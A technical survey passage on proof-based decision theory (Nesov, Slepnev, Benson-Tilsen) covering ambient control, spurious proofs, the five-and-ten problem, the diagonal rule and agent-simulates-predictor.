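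In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov (2010) argues that this explains why unchosen options look like real possibilities. For an agent that takes one box, "world() returns 1,000" contradicts the code and the axioms of arithmetic, but the agent can still reason about it as an ordinary state of affairs. One of Slepnev's readers added that the agent asserts only the true conditional "if agent()==2, then world()==1000", and never its false premise.

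An agent can still choose badly when the statements it relies on are true. Another reader described an agent that relies on a subroutine like Dai's, which assigns probabilities to statements about what each action pays instead of proving them. Suppose world() returns 1,000 if the agent returns 1 and 5 if it returns 2, but the subroutine is 99 per cent confident that action 1 pays 1 and that action 2 pays 5. The agent returns 2 and gets 5 instead of 1,000. Both of the subroutine's statements are then true, the first because its premise, that the agent returns 1, is false. Testing the subroutine's accuracy would therefore not reveal the error. A proof search avoids the error because the correct payoff for action 1 can be proved from world()'s code in a few lines. Later work showed that if the agent stops searching before it finds such a proof, a valid but misleading one can still lead it to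 choose the wrong action.

### A predictor with different code

In an ordinary control problem, an engineer has a variable to adjust, such as the setting of a valve, and a formula for how the result depends on it. Nesov points out that world() has no such variable. Replacing each call to agent() with the agent's full code leaves a single program without inputs, whose output is as fixed as that of the program for the last digit of 7 to the power 103.

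The difference is clear in his second version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor is a separate program, agent2(), that computes the same output as agent() but need not resemble it in any other way.

```
def world2():
    transparent = 1000
    opaque = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return opaque + (transparent if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

Some readers asked why the agent needs proofs, since it could replace each call to agent() with 1, run the world, do the same with 2, and choose the number that gives the better result. This works for world(). In world2(), however, the substitution changes the choice in the last line but not the forecast.

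| Assumption about the forecast | Payoff for output 1 | Payoff for output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| agent2() returns 1 regardless | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| agent2() returns 2 regardless | 0 | 1,000 |
| agent2() returns whatever agent() returns | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

In the first two rows, output 2 is worth 1,000 more, so an agent that varies only the visible call reasons like a causal decision theorist and takes both boxes. Since agent2() returns the same output, the opaque box is empty and the agent gets 1,000.

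A proof-searching agent can use the third row if it proves, within its limit, that agent() and agent2() return the same value, even if it doesn't know what that value is. For example, suppose one program finds the last digit of a power of 7 by repeated multiplication, and another divides the exponent by 4 and looks up the remainder in a list. A mathematician can prove that the programs agree for every exponent without working out the digit for any particular exponent.

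This is harder for the agent than the original problem, because its proof has to examine the code of both programs. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, a LessWrong post, assigns the work to separate parts of the agent. A "Simulator" tries to run a program for a set number of steps, and a "Correlator" searches for proofs, up to a set length, that two programs have matching structures and outputs.

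If no proof of the match fits under the limit, the agent may find no definite payoff for either action. One reader of Slepnev's post suggested that the agent look for proofs of "X and agent()==A imply world()==U", where X is an extra assumption, and give more weight to those with a short X. Slepnev replied that X could simply be "false", which is very short and, by the principle of explosion, implies every payoff, so the weighted average would be useless. Slepnev's algorithm does not supply the better account of logical uncertainty that an agent needs when it cannot find a proof.

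Nesov concludes that an agent should start from definitions of itself and the world, and work out the dependence between them. The decision problem should not specify which parts of the world depend on the agent, because even a correct statement that the agent's action enters at one point can lead a designer to overlook the others. Another example, from the discussion of Slepnev's post, has a world that calls only agent1() and agent2(), while the agent knows its own program as agent3(). The world's code does not mention agent3(), but if the agent can prove that all three programs have the same output, it decides exactly as before.

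Nesov calls this "ambient control", because the agent controls a program through any point where the agent's output makes a provable difference. This partly answers Hanson's question about which program an agent should identify with. The agent does not have to pick one description of itself in advance, but what it can control depends on which connections it can prove.

### The theorem the agent does not reach in time

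In Nesov's explanation of control, the agent usually can't infer whether a statement about its own decision, such as "agent()==1", is true, but it makes the statement true or false by acting. It can therefore work out what would follow from each action before choosing one. Nesov calls the pair of conditionals that recommends an action a "moral argument". In world2(), the moral argument for taking one box consists of "agent()==1 implies world2()==1000000" and "agent()==2 implies world2()==1000".

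If the agent returns 1, however, then PA, the theory it has been reasoning in, proves "agent()==1", because PA proves the output of any program that halts. PA therefore proves that the agent does not return 2, and by the principle of explosion it also proves that if the agent returns 2, the payoff is a thousand, a billion or any other amount. The payoffs of untaken actions look consistent only among the theorems the agent finds before it acts, since the full set of PA's theorems assigns every payoff to each untaken action.

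Finding the theorem early would ruin the comparison. Suppose the agent proved its own output halfway through the search:

1. agent()==1.
2. So agent() does not return 2.
3. So agent()==2 implies world()==1000000000, by explosion.
4. A billion is the largest payoff found, so the agent returns 2.

The agent would have proved that it takes one box and then taken both, so its theory would be inconsistent. Will Sawin, who gave this argument in the comments on Nesov's post, concluded that the agent cannot prove its own action except perhaps at the very end of its search, when it has no room left for lines 2 and 3. So if PA is consistent, no shortcut like the cycle of four for powers of 7 lets the agent prove its own output with a few lines to spare under its limit.

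The agent can start such a proof from its code, which returns the action with the higher payoff, and from its findings that one box pays 1,000,000 and two boxes pay 1,000. But it must also show that the rest of the search will not produce a higher payoff for taking both boxes. An outsider can rule this out by assuming that PA is consistent, but if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that it is. The agent could instead check every proof up to its limit, but a proof that recorded all this checking would be longer than the limit.

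An outside observer with a larger limit can find that proof, and so can the agent if it keeps reasoning after choosing an action. Nesov told Sawin that he had this later stage in mind when he doubted that anything generally prevents an agent from proving what it does. Knowing the decision causes trouble only while the agent is still using its theorems to decide.

One of Slepnev's readers tried adding the agent's rule of choice to its theory as an axiom. The axiom ruled out an action whenever the theory implied a payoff for it and a higher payoff for the alternative. In Newcomb's problem, the theory first rules out taking both boxes, which yields 1,000 rather than 1,000,000, so it proves that the agent takes one box. But a false premise implies anything, so the theory also proves "if the agent takes both, it gets a billion". Since a billion is more than 1,000,000, the axiom then rules out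 taking one box too, and the theory contradicts itself.

The reader asked why an agent should not know that it maximises utility. Another participant answered that the agent can know this, but can't use that knowledge to work out how the outcome depends on its decision. Drescher's agent made that mistake when it supposed it would choose A6 and inferred that A6 must be worth at least 7. Slepnev's agent has its rule in its program, outside the theory. The rule ranks only the payoffs the agent has found by the limit, whereas the proposed axiom applied to every payoff the theory implies.

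Because the agent can't foresee its own choice, it has difficulty with Wei Dai's case of two similar players in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When both run the same program in a symmetric game, the agent can easily prove that their outputs match. With the payoffs used earlier, it finds that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, so it cooperates. If the payoffs differ slightly between the players, neither can rely on this match. One reader tried to prove that they would still cooperate. Slepnev objected that the proof required a player to foresee its own choice, and so to assume that its own proof checker is consistent. The reader agreed and gave the example of a player that has proved that cooperating yields 5 and defecting yields 2. This player will cooperate, but it can't prove that it will, because it can't rule out that its theory is inconsistent and that the search will also find that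 defecting yields 42.

An agent cannot use this method to work out what would happen if another agent acted differently. If it runs the other agent's program and finds that the program returns 1, it can prove, for any payoff, that the payoff would have followed if the other agent had returned 2. Slepnev says that an agent reasoning about another in this way "will fail miserably", and claims only to have explained what an agent means by "could" when it thinks about its own actions.

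### Whether a fixed output leaves anything to decide

Nesov argues that the agent still has something to decide even if the code of world() already fixes its output, because that output depends on the agent's decision. The decision is also fixed, but the agent normally does not know it beforehand, and by reaching it, the agent determines what world() returns.

The agent is a good counterexample to the claim that deliberation makes no difference when the output is already determined. The program that computes the last digit of 7 to the power 103 was always going to return 3, but it does so by multiplying. Similarly, agent() returns 1 because its search finds a higher payoff for 1. If a programmer rewrote world() so that taking both boxes paid more, the same search would lead the agent to return 2.

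The objection also doesn't distinguish programs the agent controls from those it plainly does not, because every deterministic program without input has a fixed output. If world() ignores the agent and returns the last digit of 7 to the power 103, the agent can prove that the payoff is 3 whether it returns 1 or 2, so its choice makes no difference. In Newcomb's problem, it finds a payoff of 1,000,000 for one action and 1,000 for the other. Since the output is fixed in both cases, that fact can't show that the agent lacks control in Newcomb's problem.

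Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, draws a similar distinction for human choice by comparing a player who predicts that she will lose a game with one who decides to lose it. The player who predicts considers evidence, such as her opponent's skill, while the one who decides considers the reasons for losing. An observer who proves "agent()==1" by copying out the agent's run is like the player who predicts, and the agent's theorems about payoffs are more like the reasons of the player who decides. The parallel is imperfect because the agent works with proofs in both cases, and only its program determines which proofs it treats as reasons to act.

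It can also be impossible to tell a person correctly what they will do, even if their action is fixed. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) discusses Bob, who will try to do the opposite of whatever a prediction machine tells him he will do. Either the prediction is wrong or Bob fails to defy it. The same conflict arises if Bob is good at predicting his own actions and inclined to defy his predictions. Slepnev's agent isn't designed to defy predictions, but an early proof of its own output would have much the same effect, because explosion would give it a reason to do something else.

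Nesov's answer is less convincing as an account of the agent's alternatives. He writes that the agent can determine the truth of statements about its decision "any way it likes". But the code of agent() and world() allows only one output. An agent that returns 1 could have returned 2 only if its own code or the world it reasons about were different. The phrase is best taken to mean that the agent does whatever its comparison of payoffs favours.

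That comparison depends on how far the agent has searched. An observer who has proved "agent()==1" can derive any payoff for taking both boxes, so she can no longer use the proofs to contrast 1,000,000 with 1,000, even though the programs have not changed. As one of Slepnev's readers observed, the argument guarantees the payoff of the action the agent takes, but gives no clear meaning to the claim that another action would have had a lower payoff. The agent's method works for choosing an action, but it doesn't explain what would have made the agent's judgement about the rejected option correct.

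## How knowledge of its own decision can mislead an agent (2010 to 2012)

In the example from Slepnev's readers, the subroutine that led an agent to take 5 instead of 1,000 produced only true statements. The statement that action 1 pays 1 was true only because the agent did not take action 1.

A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* remarked that such a subroutine can be "100% truthful and evil at the same time", because making true statements is not the same as making provable ones. Acting only on statements it can prove does not always make an agent safe, because even a sound theory can prove misleading statements about the agent's payoffs. A spurious proof is a valid proof about an action's payoff that is possible only because the agent does not take that action.

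### The five-and-ten problem

In the standard example, an agent can take 5 or 10, and the world pays it the amount it takes. The agent reasons in PA and knows its own code and the world's. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0". The agent searches for a proof of S in PA, up to a generous limit. If it finds one, it takes 5, since S makes 5 look better. Otherwise it takes 10.

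1. Suppose PA proves S.
2. The agent finds the proof and takes 5.
3. The world pays 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent does not take 10, so the second half of S has a false premise and is true as well.
5. So if PA proves S, then S is true.
6. Lines 1 to 5 use only the code of the agent and the world, so PA can reproduce them. PA therefore proves "if PA proves S, then S is true".
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
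8. The agent finds a proof of S, takes 5 and misses the 10.

Löb's theorem in its usual form concerns proofs of any length. A version for proofs of limited length covers this agent if its limit is large enough.

PA is still sound, and S is true. If PA had not proved S, the agent would have taken 10 and S would have been false, so S is true because the agent acts on it. PA also proves the natural statement "taking 10 yields 10", which follows from the world's code in a line or two. This statement and S together imply that the agent does not take 10, which is correct. The agent never uses the natural statement because it searches only for S.

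An agent can go wrong without singling out S. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) considers an agent that searches for a proof of each action's payoff, then takes the action with the higher payoff. Suppose PA proves that this agent takes 5. PA then proves that it does not take 10 and, by explosion, that taking 10 yields 0. If the agent finds that proof before any proof of another payoff for 10, it assigns a payoff of 5 to taking 5 and 0 to taking 10, so it takes 5. Thus, if PA proves that the agent takes 5, it does, and Löb's theorem again turns this conditional into a proof that the agent takes 5.

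Benson-Tilsen marks the two steps where the argument needs PA to prove facts about the order of the search. PA must prove that the agent finds a proof of "taking 5 yields 5", and that if "taking 10 yields 0" has a proof, the agent finds it before a proof of any other payoff for 10. If PA could prove these facts for every agent, the same reasoning would also prove that the agent takes 10, and PA would be inconsistent.

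Slepnev's 2010 agent compares the highest payoffs it has proved for each action within a limit on proof length, so a proof that choosing 10 yields 0 does no harm if the agent also proves that choosing 10 yields 10. The first proof can still mislead the agent if the second is too long for the limit, or if the agent has no limit and stops as soon as it has some payoff for every action.

### A searcher that returns only one kind of proof

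Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs could mislead agents of this type. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) illustrates the problem with a specific program. The agent receives a proof from a separate program, the searcher, and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields 10.

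The searcher goes through all possible proofs but returns only a proof of the statement X, "action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields at most 5". If X is provable, the searcher finds the proof, the agent takes action 1, and X is true. By Löb's theorem, X is provable. The agent receives a proof that passes every check and loses 5 by following it. (A proof is too short to contain a full copy of itself, so X refers to it indirectly, as whatever the searcher returns.)

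In the discussion under Slepnev's post, Nesov attributed the danger to a searcher that rejects natural proofs until it finds the spurious one, and an agent that acts on the proof it receives. An ordinary searcher accepts any proof about which action is best. Nesov called this searcher's selectivity "motivated skepticism", and it is enough to make the conclusion the searcher is looking for true.

A programmer could build such a searcher by accident. Slepnev's example adds a long calculation to the branch of the world where the payoff is 10. The natural proof that action 2 is best becomes longer because it must now include the calculation. The spurious proof for action 1 stays about the same length because it doesn't depend on that branch. If the searcher tries actions that are likely to have short proofs first, which seems a harmless way to save time, it may find the spurious proof first.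 If the long calculation ends in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the agent may choose the right action because of a spurious proof, so a good result would not show that its reasoning was sound.

A participant called orthonormal asked whether some world could also mislead an agent that checks proofs strictly in order of length and acts on the first one that supports an action. Slepnev did not know. Another reader proposed several such worlds, but Slepnev found gaps in the arguments or questioned their steps.

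Readers had already suggested ways to tell spurious proofs from natural ones. One was to reject an implication if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its premise or prove its conclusion outright. Slepnev replied that he could defeat this test by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer. Any guarantee would then depend on details of how the agent lists its proofs, which nobody knew how to treat formally.

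Another idea was to give every action a small chance of happening at random, so that the agent can never prove it won't take that action. This causes trouble in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor runs a copy of the agent. Suppose the agent and the copy both normally take two boxes, and each has an independent chance of acting at random. If the agent takes one box at random, the copy has almost certainly still taken two, so the opaque box is almost certainly empty. The agent then concludes that taking one box is worth almost nothing, much as a causal decision theorist would. If the random actions always happen together, the agent compares its options correctly, but only because the designer has told it where its copies are, and finding them was part of the problem.

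### The diagonal rule

Nesov's remedy, which he had stated explicitly by April 2011, prevents spurious proofs rather than trying to recognise them. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks for each action whether its theory proves that it will not take that action. If it finds such a proof, it takes the action immediately. This is the diagonal rule, which participants also call "playing chicken with the universe".

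In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) built the rule into a complete agent. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program halts. Turing showed that no program can do this, so the agent is a mathematical model that nobody could run. The agent uses the oracle only to find out whether PA proves a given statement, however long the proof, by checking whether a program that searches for a proof would halt.

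1. For each action, the agent asks whether PA proves that it does not take that action. If so, it takes the action and stops.
2. For each action, it looks for a payoff that PA proves to follow from the action. If some action has none, it gives up.
3. It takes the action with the highest payoff.

In Newcomb's problem, PA can prove from the world's code alone that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000. Suppose PA also proved that taking one box yields 42. The world returns only one value, so PA would prove that the agent does not take one box. The agent would then take one box under step 1, making PA's theorem false, which cannot happen if PA is sound. So the agent never acts under step 1, each action has exactly one provable payoff, and the agent takes one box.

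The oracle changes what PA can prove about the agent. PA can prove absurd payoffs for the action the 2010 agent rejects, and only the proof limit keeps them out of the agent's comparison. A proof cannot follow the oracle agent's run step by step, because PA cannot prove all the oracle's answers. PA also never proves that the oracle agent takes one box. If it did, it would also prove that the agent does not take both, and step 1 would then make the agent take both.

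Even the infinite set of all PA's theorems therefore gives each action a single payoff. This lets Slepnev define the best action as the one PA proves to be best, whereas his definition for the earlier agent had to refer to an arbitrary limit. It also gives the claim that the rejected action would have had a lower payoff a clear meaning, though only relative to a theory. Someone who accepts that PA is sound can prove in a stronger theory that the agent takes one box.

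#### Consistency is not enough

Slepnev first wrote that acting under step 1 would make the theory inconsistent. A reader called Misha pointed out that it would only make the theory unsound, and Slepnev corrected the post. The difference can change the agent's choice. Let T be PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. T is consistent if PA is, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. But T proves that T is inconsistent, and hence that T proves every statement. Suppose the agent uses T in place of PA and checks "one box" before "both boxes".

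1. T proves "T proves that the agent does not take one box".
2. T also proves that an agent with this code would then take one box. So T proves that the agent takes one box, and hence that it does not take both.
3. Since T is consistent, it does not also prove that the agent does not take one box. The agent's first check finds nothing.
4. Its second check finds the theorem from line 2, so it takes both boxes.

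The agent would do the same whatever the boxes contained. Readers commenting on Slepnev's post worked out the general result that a consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency makes a two-action agent take whichever action it checks second. T is wrong about the agent's output even though it is consistent. A consistent theory that includes Q can't be wrong in this way about an ordinary program that halts, but it can be wrong about a program that consults an oracle.

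#### Versions without an oracle

An agent without an oracle can apply the diagonal rule to a limited range of proofs. Nesov (2012) works this out for Newcomb's problem in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*. The natural proofs of the two payoffs do not depend on the agent's code, so a designer can find their maximum length, L. If the agent goes through proofs in order of length, it will have proved both payoffs by the time it has covered length L, and it must not prove what it will do before then.

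If the agent also found a spurious proof of length L or less that one box yields 0, it could combine this with the natural proof that one box yields 1,000,000 and prove, in little more than 2L, that it does not take one box. The designer therefore makes the rule cover all proofs up to that length. For instance, if the natural proofs are at most 1,000 symbols long, the rule has to cover proofs a little longer than 2,000 symbols. A spurious proof of at most 1,000 symbols would then lead to a proof, within the rule's range, that the agent does not take some action, and the agent would take that action. Since the agent is an ordinary program that halts, its theory would be inconsistent.

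The designer has to know L. A reader called endoself pointed out that the range of the rule is part of the agent's code, so extending the range might lengthen the proofs and increase L. Nesov agreed that this could happen in general, though not in his example, and said the method needs an upper bound on L that still holds after the extension.

Slepnev's case with the long calculation shows how the finite rule can fail. If the natural proof for the better action is longer than the range of the rule, the agent can find a spurious payoff but be unable to derive the contradiction that would trigger the rule. Slepnev posted a model with no fixed proof limit later in March 2012, and the LessWrong wiki entry *Ambient decision theory* lists it with the other versions. Without a fixed limit, an agent can search until it has a payoff for every action, note the length of the longest proof it used, and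 then apply the diagonal rule to proofs up to a much greater length. The agent then doesn't need to know L in advance, but a sufficiently long natural proof could still lie outside the extended range.

#### Whether the rule is necessary

Benson-Tilsen proves that nothing else guarantees the best choice for one class of agents with a halting oracle. For each action, such an agent checks a list of possible payoffs in a fixed order and keeps the first one that PA proves for that action.

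In the five-and-ten problem, let the list of payoffs for both actions be 0, 5, 10, and let the agent take 5 if the two actions tie. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take 10. By explosion, PA also proves that taking 10 yields 0, so the agent records a payoff of 0 for taking 10. Whatever payoff it records for taking 5 is at least as high, so it takes 5 and does not take 10. PA can reproduce this argument, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent does not take 10. The agent therefore records 0 for taking 10 and 5 for taking 5, and takes 5. It goes wrong because it tries the low payoffs first, though nothing in the design was meant to mislead it.

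If both lists start with 10, a proof that the agent does not take 10 would make it assign that action the highest possible payoff. The agent would then take an action that PA had proved it does not take, which is impossible if PA is sound. Benson-Tilsen shows that putting the highest possible payoff first for every action is the only order that guarantees the best choice, given only the actions and the possible payoffs. This order has the same effect as the diagonal rule. The theorem does not cover agents that search in other ways, such as the 2010 agent, which needs no diagonal rule when its natural proofs fit within its limit.

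Benson-Tilsen is not satisfied with the rule, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. If the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs, the obvious counterpart of the rule is to take any action that has probability 0. In one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal, which is greater than 0 but smaller than any ordinary positive number.

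The rule also does not help when the theory cannot prove a definite payoff for some action, and the oracle agent then gives up at step 2. Slepnev said this often happens in games between players with different positions, and he did not claim to have a good solution for them. He considered his method adequate when easy proofs connect each action with its payoff, but not for the Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal players or for a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent knows too much about the predictor.

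### Agent simulates predictor

Drescher proposed this variant in April 2010 under the name "Agent simulates predictor". The predictor has little computing power. It relies on a general understanding of how the agent decides and how much the agent can compute, without running the agent's code. The agent has far more computing power and can run the predictor's code in full.

1. The agent runs the predictor and learns its forecast.
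2. The forecast is now a definite fact for the agent. Whichever forecast it is, taking both boxes yields 1,000 more than taking one.
3. The agent therefore takes both boxes.
4. The predictor can work out lines 1 to 3 in general terms without running the agent, so it forecasts "both boxes" and leaves the opaque box empty.
5. The agent gets 1,000.

An agent too weak to run the predictor, but able to prove that the forecast would match its choice, would take one box and get 1,000,000. The stronger agent has the same goal and the same method of choosing, and its extra theorem about the forecast is true. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* later treats the problem formally. In that treatment, the agent's theory proves that taking one box yields nothing but does not prove that it yields a million. The accompanying discussion notes that the agent's theory also can't prove the predictor's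 theory consistent, so taking both boxes is arguably the right choice given what the agent can prove.

Wei Dai had described the same difficulty for the Prisoner's Dilemma in a text of January 2011, which appears in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. Player A must move within 10<sup>100</sup> steps of computation, and player B has vastly more. While B works out what would follow from each of its moves, it is likely to run A's program and so prove what A does. Once B has that proof, it does better by defecting, whichever move A makes. If A can foresee this, it defects too. With the payoffs used earlier, each player then gets 1 instead of the 2 they could have had by cooperating. Dai called this the "unintentional simulation" problem because B comes across the proof in an ordinary search, without setting out to run A.

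The diagonal rule as it stands does not help, because it prevents the agent only from proving its own output, and here the agent proves the output of another program, the predictor. Nesov proposed extending the rule to cover the predictor's output. His predictor looks for a proof that the agent takes one box, forecasts "one box" if it finds a proof, and forecasts "both boxes" otherwise. If the predictor's theory is sound, it forecasts "one box" only when the agent takes one box.

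The agent then searches up to M steps for a proof that the forecast is "one box". If it finds such a proof, it takes both boxes, which makes the forecast wrong. A sound predictor never makes that kind of wrong forecast, so the agent cannot find the proof within M steps. It may still be able to prove that if it takes one box, the forecast is "one box". Nesov hoped that this would make the agent simple enough for the weak predictor to analyse, and that both would settle on one box.

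Slepnev asked whether the predictor would simply forecast that such an agent takes both boxes. Nesov answered that the agent should be unable to infer the forecast outright, but able to infer it on the assumption that it takes one box. Dai reported that neither he nor Slepnev understood this answer. He argued that if the predictor forecasts "one box", a record of its run is a proof that it does so, and the proof's length is proportional to the predictor's running time. An agent that lists all proofs up to a sufficient length must therefore find it.

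Nesov replied that the agent would not search that far. M would be very small compared with what the agent could compute, and the agent would decide as soon as it had proved the conditional about the forecast. This answers Dai's objection only if the conditional has a proof much shorter than the predictor's run, and Nesov did not show that it does. The predictor's forecast depends on its own search for proofs about the agent, so the conditional is much harder to prove than the payoffs in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Nesov listed as an open problem a formal analysis proving that the agent takes one box and that the predictor forecasts this.

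Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat as opponents whose behaviour it should avoid predicting, and thought this problem might defeat the approach. Nesov said that his post did not offer a complete decision algorithm. He suggested that the agent might avoid predicting any events, as long as it could still work out what would happen if it took each action. It would then not need to identify opponents, but nobody had shown that an agent could avoid predicting what will happen while still predicting what would follow from each action.

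### What the agent must not know while it decides

The oracle agent is evidence against the idea that spurious proofs arise because these agents know too much logic. It can find out whether PA proves any given statement, with no limit on proof length, and it still takes one box in Newcomb's problem. However, it does not learn from PA which action it will take. PA can still prove that taking one box yields 1,000,000, because that statement is about what follows from the action, not whether the action happens.

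Nesov makes the same distinction for the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player should not be able to prove "I cooperate" before it has decided, but it should be able to prove "if I cooperate, the other player cooperates", because without such conditionals it has no reason to cooperate. In the comments, he suggests that an agent's control over an event may consist in being unable to predict the event outright but able to predict it if it assumes any given one of its actions.

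"Agent simulates predictor" shows that an agent can be misled by learning a predictor's forecast too early, as well as by learning its own output too early. The forecast is supposed to match the output, so it depends on the agent's choice, but an agent that proves the forecast first can no longer see how.

Knowing less logic in general would make the agent choose worse. For example, it might fail to prove that a predictor with different code returns the same value as its own program, and so have no reason to take one box. Benson-Tilsen suggests that some loss of self-knowledge may be unavoidable for an agent that knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, and takes this as a reason to develop a theory of logical uncertainty, in which an agent could reason about outputs it has not yet computed.

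## An agent with inconsistent knowledge still makes one decision (2012)

The diagonal rule prevents an agent from proving what it will do before it acts. In 2012 a LessWrong participant called gRR asked whether a good agent needs this restriction. The question came up in a discussion of whether a causal decision theorist facing Newcomb's problem should take one box because it might be the copy that the predictor is running. gRR used "free will" to mean that an agent cannot prove its decision in advance, and said that an agent without this kind of free will becomes inconsistent.

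The reply, apparently from Nesov, was that knowing the decision does harm only if the agent uses this knowledge to make the decision, so that its choice no longer depends on what each action leads to. According to the reply, the decision also "can't be 'inconsistent', as it's part of the territory". An agent's knowledge may be inconsistent, and therefore useless, but there is still a fact about what the agent's "gibbering self" decides. gRR accepted this and explained that "inconsistent" was a poor description of a worry about the agent's proof system.

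### Whether an agent may know its decision

gRR still expected the trouble that Will Sawin had pointed out. An agent that proved early that it takes one box could derive by explosion that taking both yields 10<sup>10</sup> dollars, and so take both.

The answer was that an agent can't change its decision in this way, but can only determine it "in a stupid way". If the theory is consistent and proves that the agent takes one box, then the agent does so. Whatever else the agent proves before acting must be consistent with that. For instance, it might prove that taking both boxes loses $300.

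The agent's search method determines which of these absurd payoffs it finds. Slepnev's 2010 agent, which compares the highest payoffs it can prove, would choose the action with the payoff of 10<sup>10</sup> dollars, so if its theory is consistent, it never finds an early proof of its own output. An agent that stops at the first payoff for each action could find the loss of $300 first and take one box for a bad reason. Neither agent changes its decision.

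gRR agreed that under the diagonal rule a sound theory never yields such a proof before the agent decides, but regarded this as a limitation, and suggested an agent that could do without it:

1. List the calls in the world's code to programs that take no input.
2. Try to prove, for each of these programs, that it returns the same value as the agent.
3. For each action, put that action in place of every call with a proven match, and calculate the payoff.
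4. Return the action with the highest payoff.

In the version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor has different code, this agent first proves that the predictor's output matches its own. Substituting 1 for both outputs gives 1,000,000, and substituting 2 gives 1,000, so the agent returns 1. The principle of explosion can't affect this comparison, even if the agent already knows that it returns 1, because the agent calculates with altered code and never reasons from the false premise "agent()==2".

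Another participant had tried a similar design, in which the agent looks for a formula that provably gives the world's payoff from the agent's action. But many formulas do this. An agent might first find the formula "1,000, whatever the action", see no advantage in taking one box, and take both. The payoff would then be 1,000, so the formula would be correct.

gRR's agent has a related problem. Suppose it has proved that it returns 1, and the world also runs a program for the last digit of 7 to the power 100, which is 1. The agent can now prove that this program's output matches its own. In step 3 it would replace the digit with 2 when considering action 2, as though its choice could affect a power of 7. Without the proof of its own output, it could not have made this match so easily. Knowledge of the decision can therefore mislead an agent even without explosion, because the agent can no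 longer tell programs that depend on its choice from programs that happen to return the same number.

### An agent that can prove anything

The claim about inconsistent knowledge is easiest to check with a small example in which an agent must choose between action 1, which yields 5, and action 2, which yields 10.

```
def world():
    return 5 if agent() == 1 else 10
```

The agent reasons in PA with one extra axiom, that the program for the last digit of 7 to the power 103 returns 7. PA proves that this program returns 3 and nothing else, so the agent's theory is inconsistent. The agent goes through every proof up to its limit and records any payoff of 0, 5 or 10 that it can prove for each action. It then returns the action with the highest recorded payoff, or the lower-numbered action if there is a tie. If the limit is large enough, the search includes these steps:

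1. The program for the last digit returns 3. (PA proves this.)
2. The program does not return 7. (It returns only one value.)
3. The program returns 7. (The extra axiom.)
4. So agent()==1 implies world()==10, by explosion.
5. So agent()==2 implies world()==10, also by explosion.

The agent records a payoff of 10 for both actions. No payoff on its list is higher, so the result is a tie and the agent returns 1. It gets 5. (Without the list of three possible payoffs, it could prove a payoff of any size for either action, and its choice would depend on how large a number fits under the limit.)

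The theory proves everything, including "agent()==1", "agent()==2" and the claim that the agent returns nothing, but only "agent()==1" is true. An outsider who reasons in PA can establish this by tracing the agent's run, much as she would trace the program for the last digit. She doesn't have to accept the agent's false axiom, because she treats its proofs as strings of symbols that it generates and checks.

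She doesn't need the whole run either. She only has to show that the proofs ending in lines 4 and 5 fit within the limit, that the agent records no payoff above 10, and that ties go to action 1. This proof is much shorter than the one she would need for a similar agent that reasons in PA alone, because for that agent she would also have to rule out a higher payoff for the action it rejects. She can skip that step here because the contradiction has already produced the highest payoff the agent can record.

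The inconsistent agent can find the same short proof, because its theory contains all of PA. It may therefore correctly prove what it will decide before it acts. The proof doesn't help the agent, because it can prove the opposite just as easily and its program uses neither theorem.

#### Changing the search

Another agent with the same inconsistent theory acts on the first recommendation it proves, where a recommendation is a statement that gives a payoff for each action and a higher one for the action it recommends. By explosion the theory proves both of these:

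- Action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 0.
- Action 1 yields 0 and action 2 yields 5.

The two proofs have the same length. Suppose they are also shorter than any other proof of a recommendation. If the agent sorts proofs of equal length alphabetically, with 0 before 5, it finds the recommendation for action 2 first. It takes action 2 and gets 10, although the payoff in its proof was only 5. An agent that sorts them in reverse finds the recommendation for action 1 first and gets 5.

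The search order is part of the code, so these are two programs with one output each, not one agent whose decision is undetermined. The contradictory theory recommends both actions, and the rest of the program determines which one the agent takes.

The contradiction may also lie beyond the proof limit. Proving that the program for the last digit returns 3 takes a number of steps, while each payoff follows from the world's code in a line or two. Suppose the limit allows proofs of the payoffs but not of the contradiction, and no proof within the limit uses the false axiom. The original agent, which compares the highest payoffs, then records 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2, so it takes action 2 and gets 10.

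| Theory and method of choice | What the agent acts on | Output | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA alone, highest payoffs | 5 for action 1, 10 for action 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Inconsistent, highest payoffs | 10 for both actions | 1 | 5 |
| Inconsistent, first recommendation, alphabetical | 0 for action 1, 5 for action 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Inconsistent, first recommendation, reversed | 5 for action 1, 0 for action 2 | 1 | 5 |
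| Inconsistent, highest payoffs, contradiction beyond the limit | 5 for action 1, 10 for action 2 | 2 | 10 |

Giving the last agent more computing power would make it choose worse. With a larger limit, it would find the contradiction, record a payoff of 10 for both actions and take action 1. The false axiom could also mislead it under the smaller limit if the payoff depended on the digit the axiom describes. For example, if action 1 had a payoff of 10 when the last digit was 7 and 0 otherwise, the agent could conclude in a line or two that action 1 has a payoff of 10.

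### A determined output can be a bad choice

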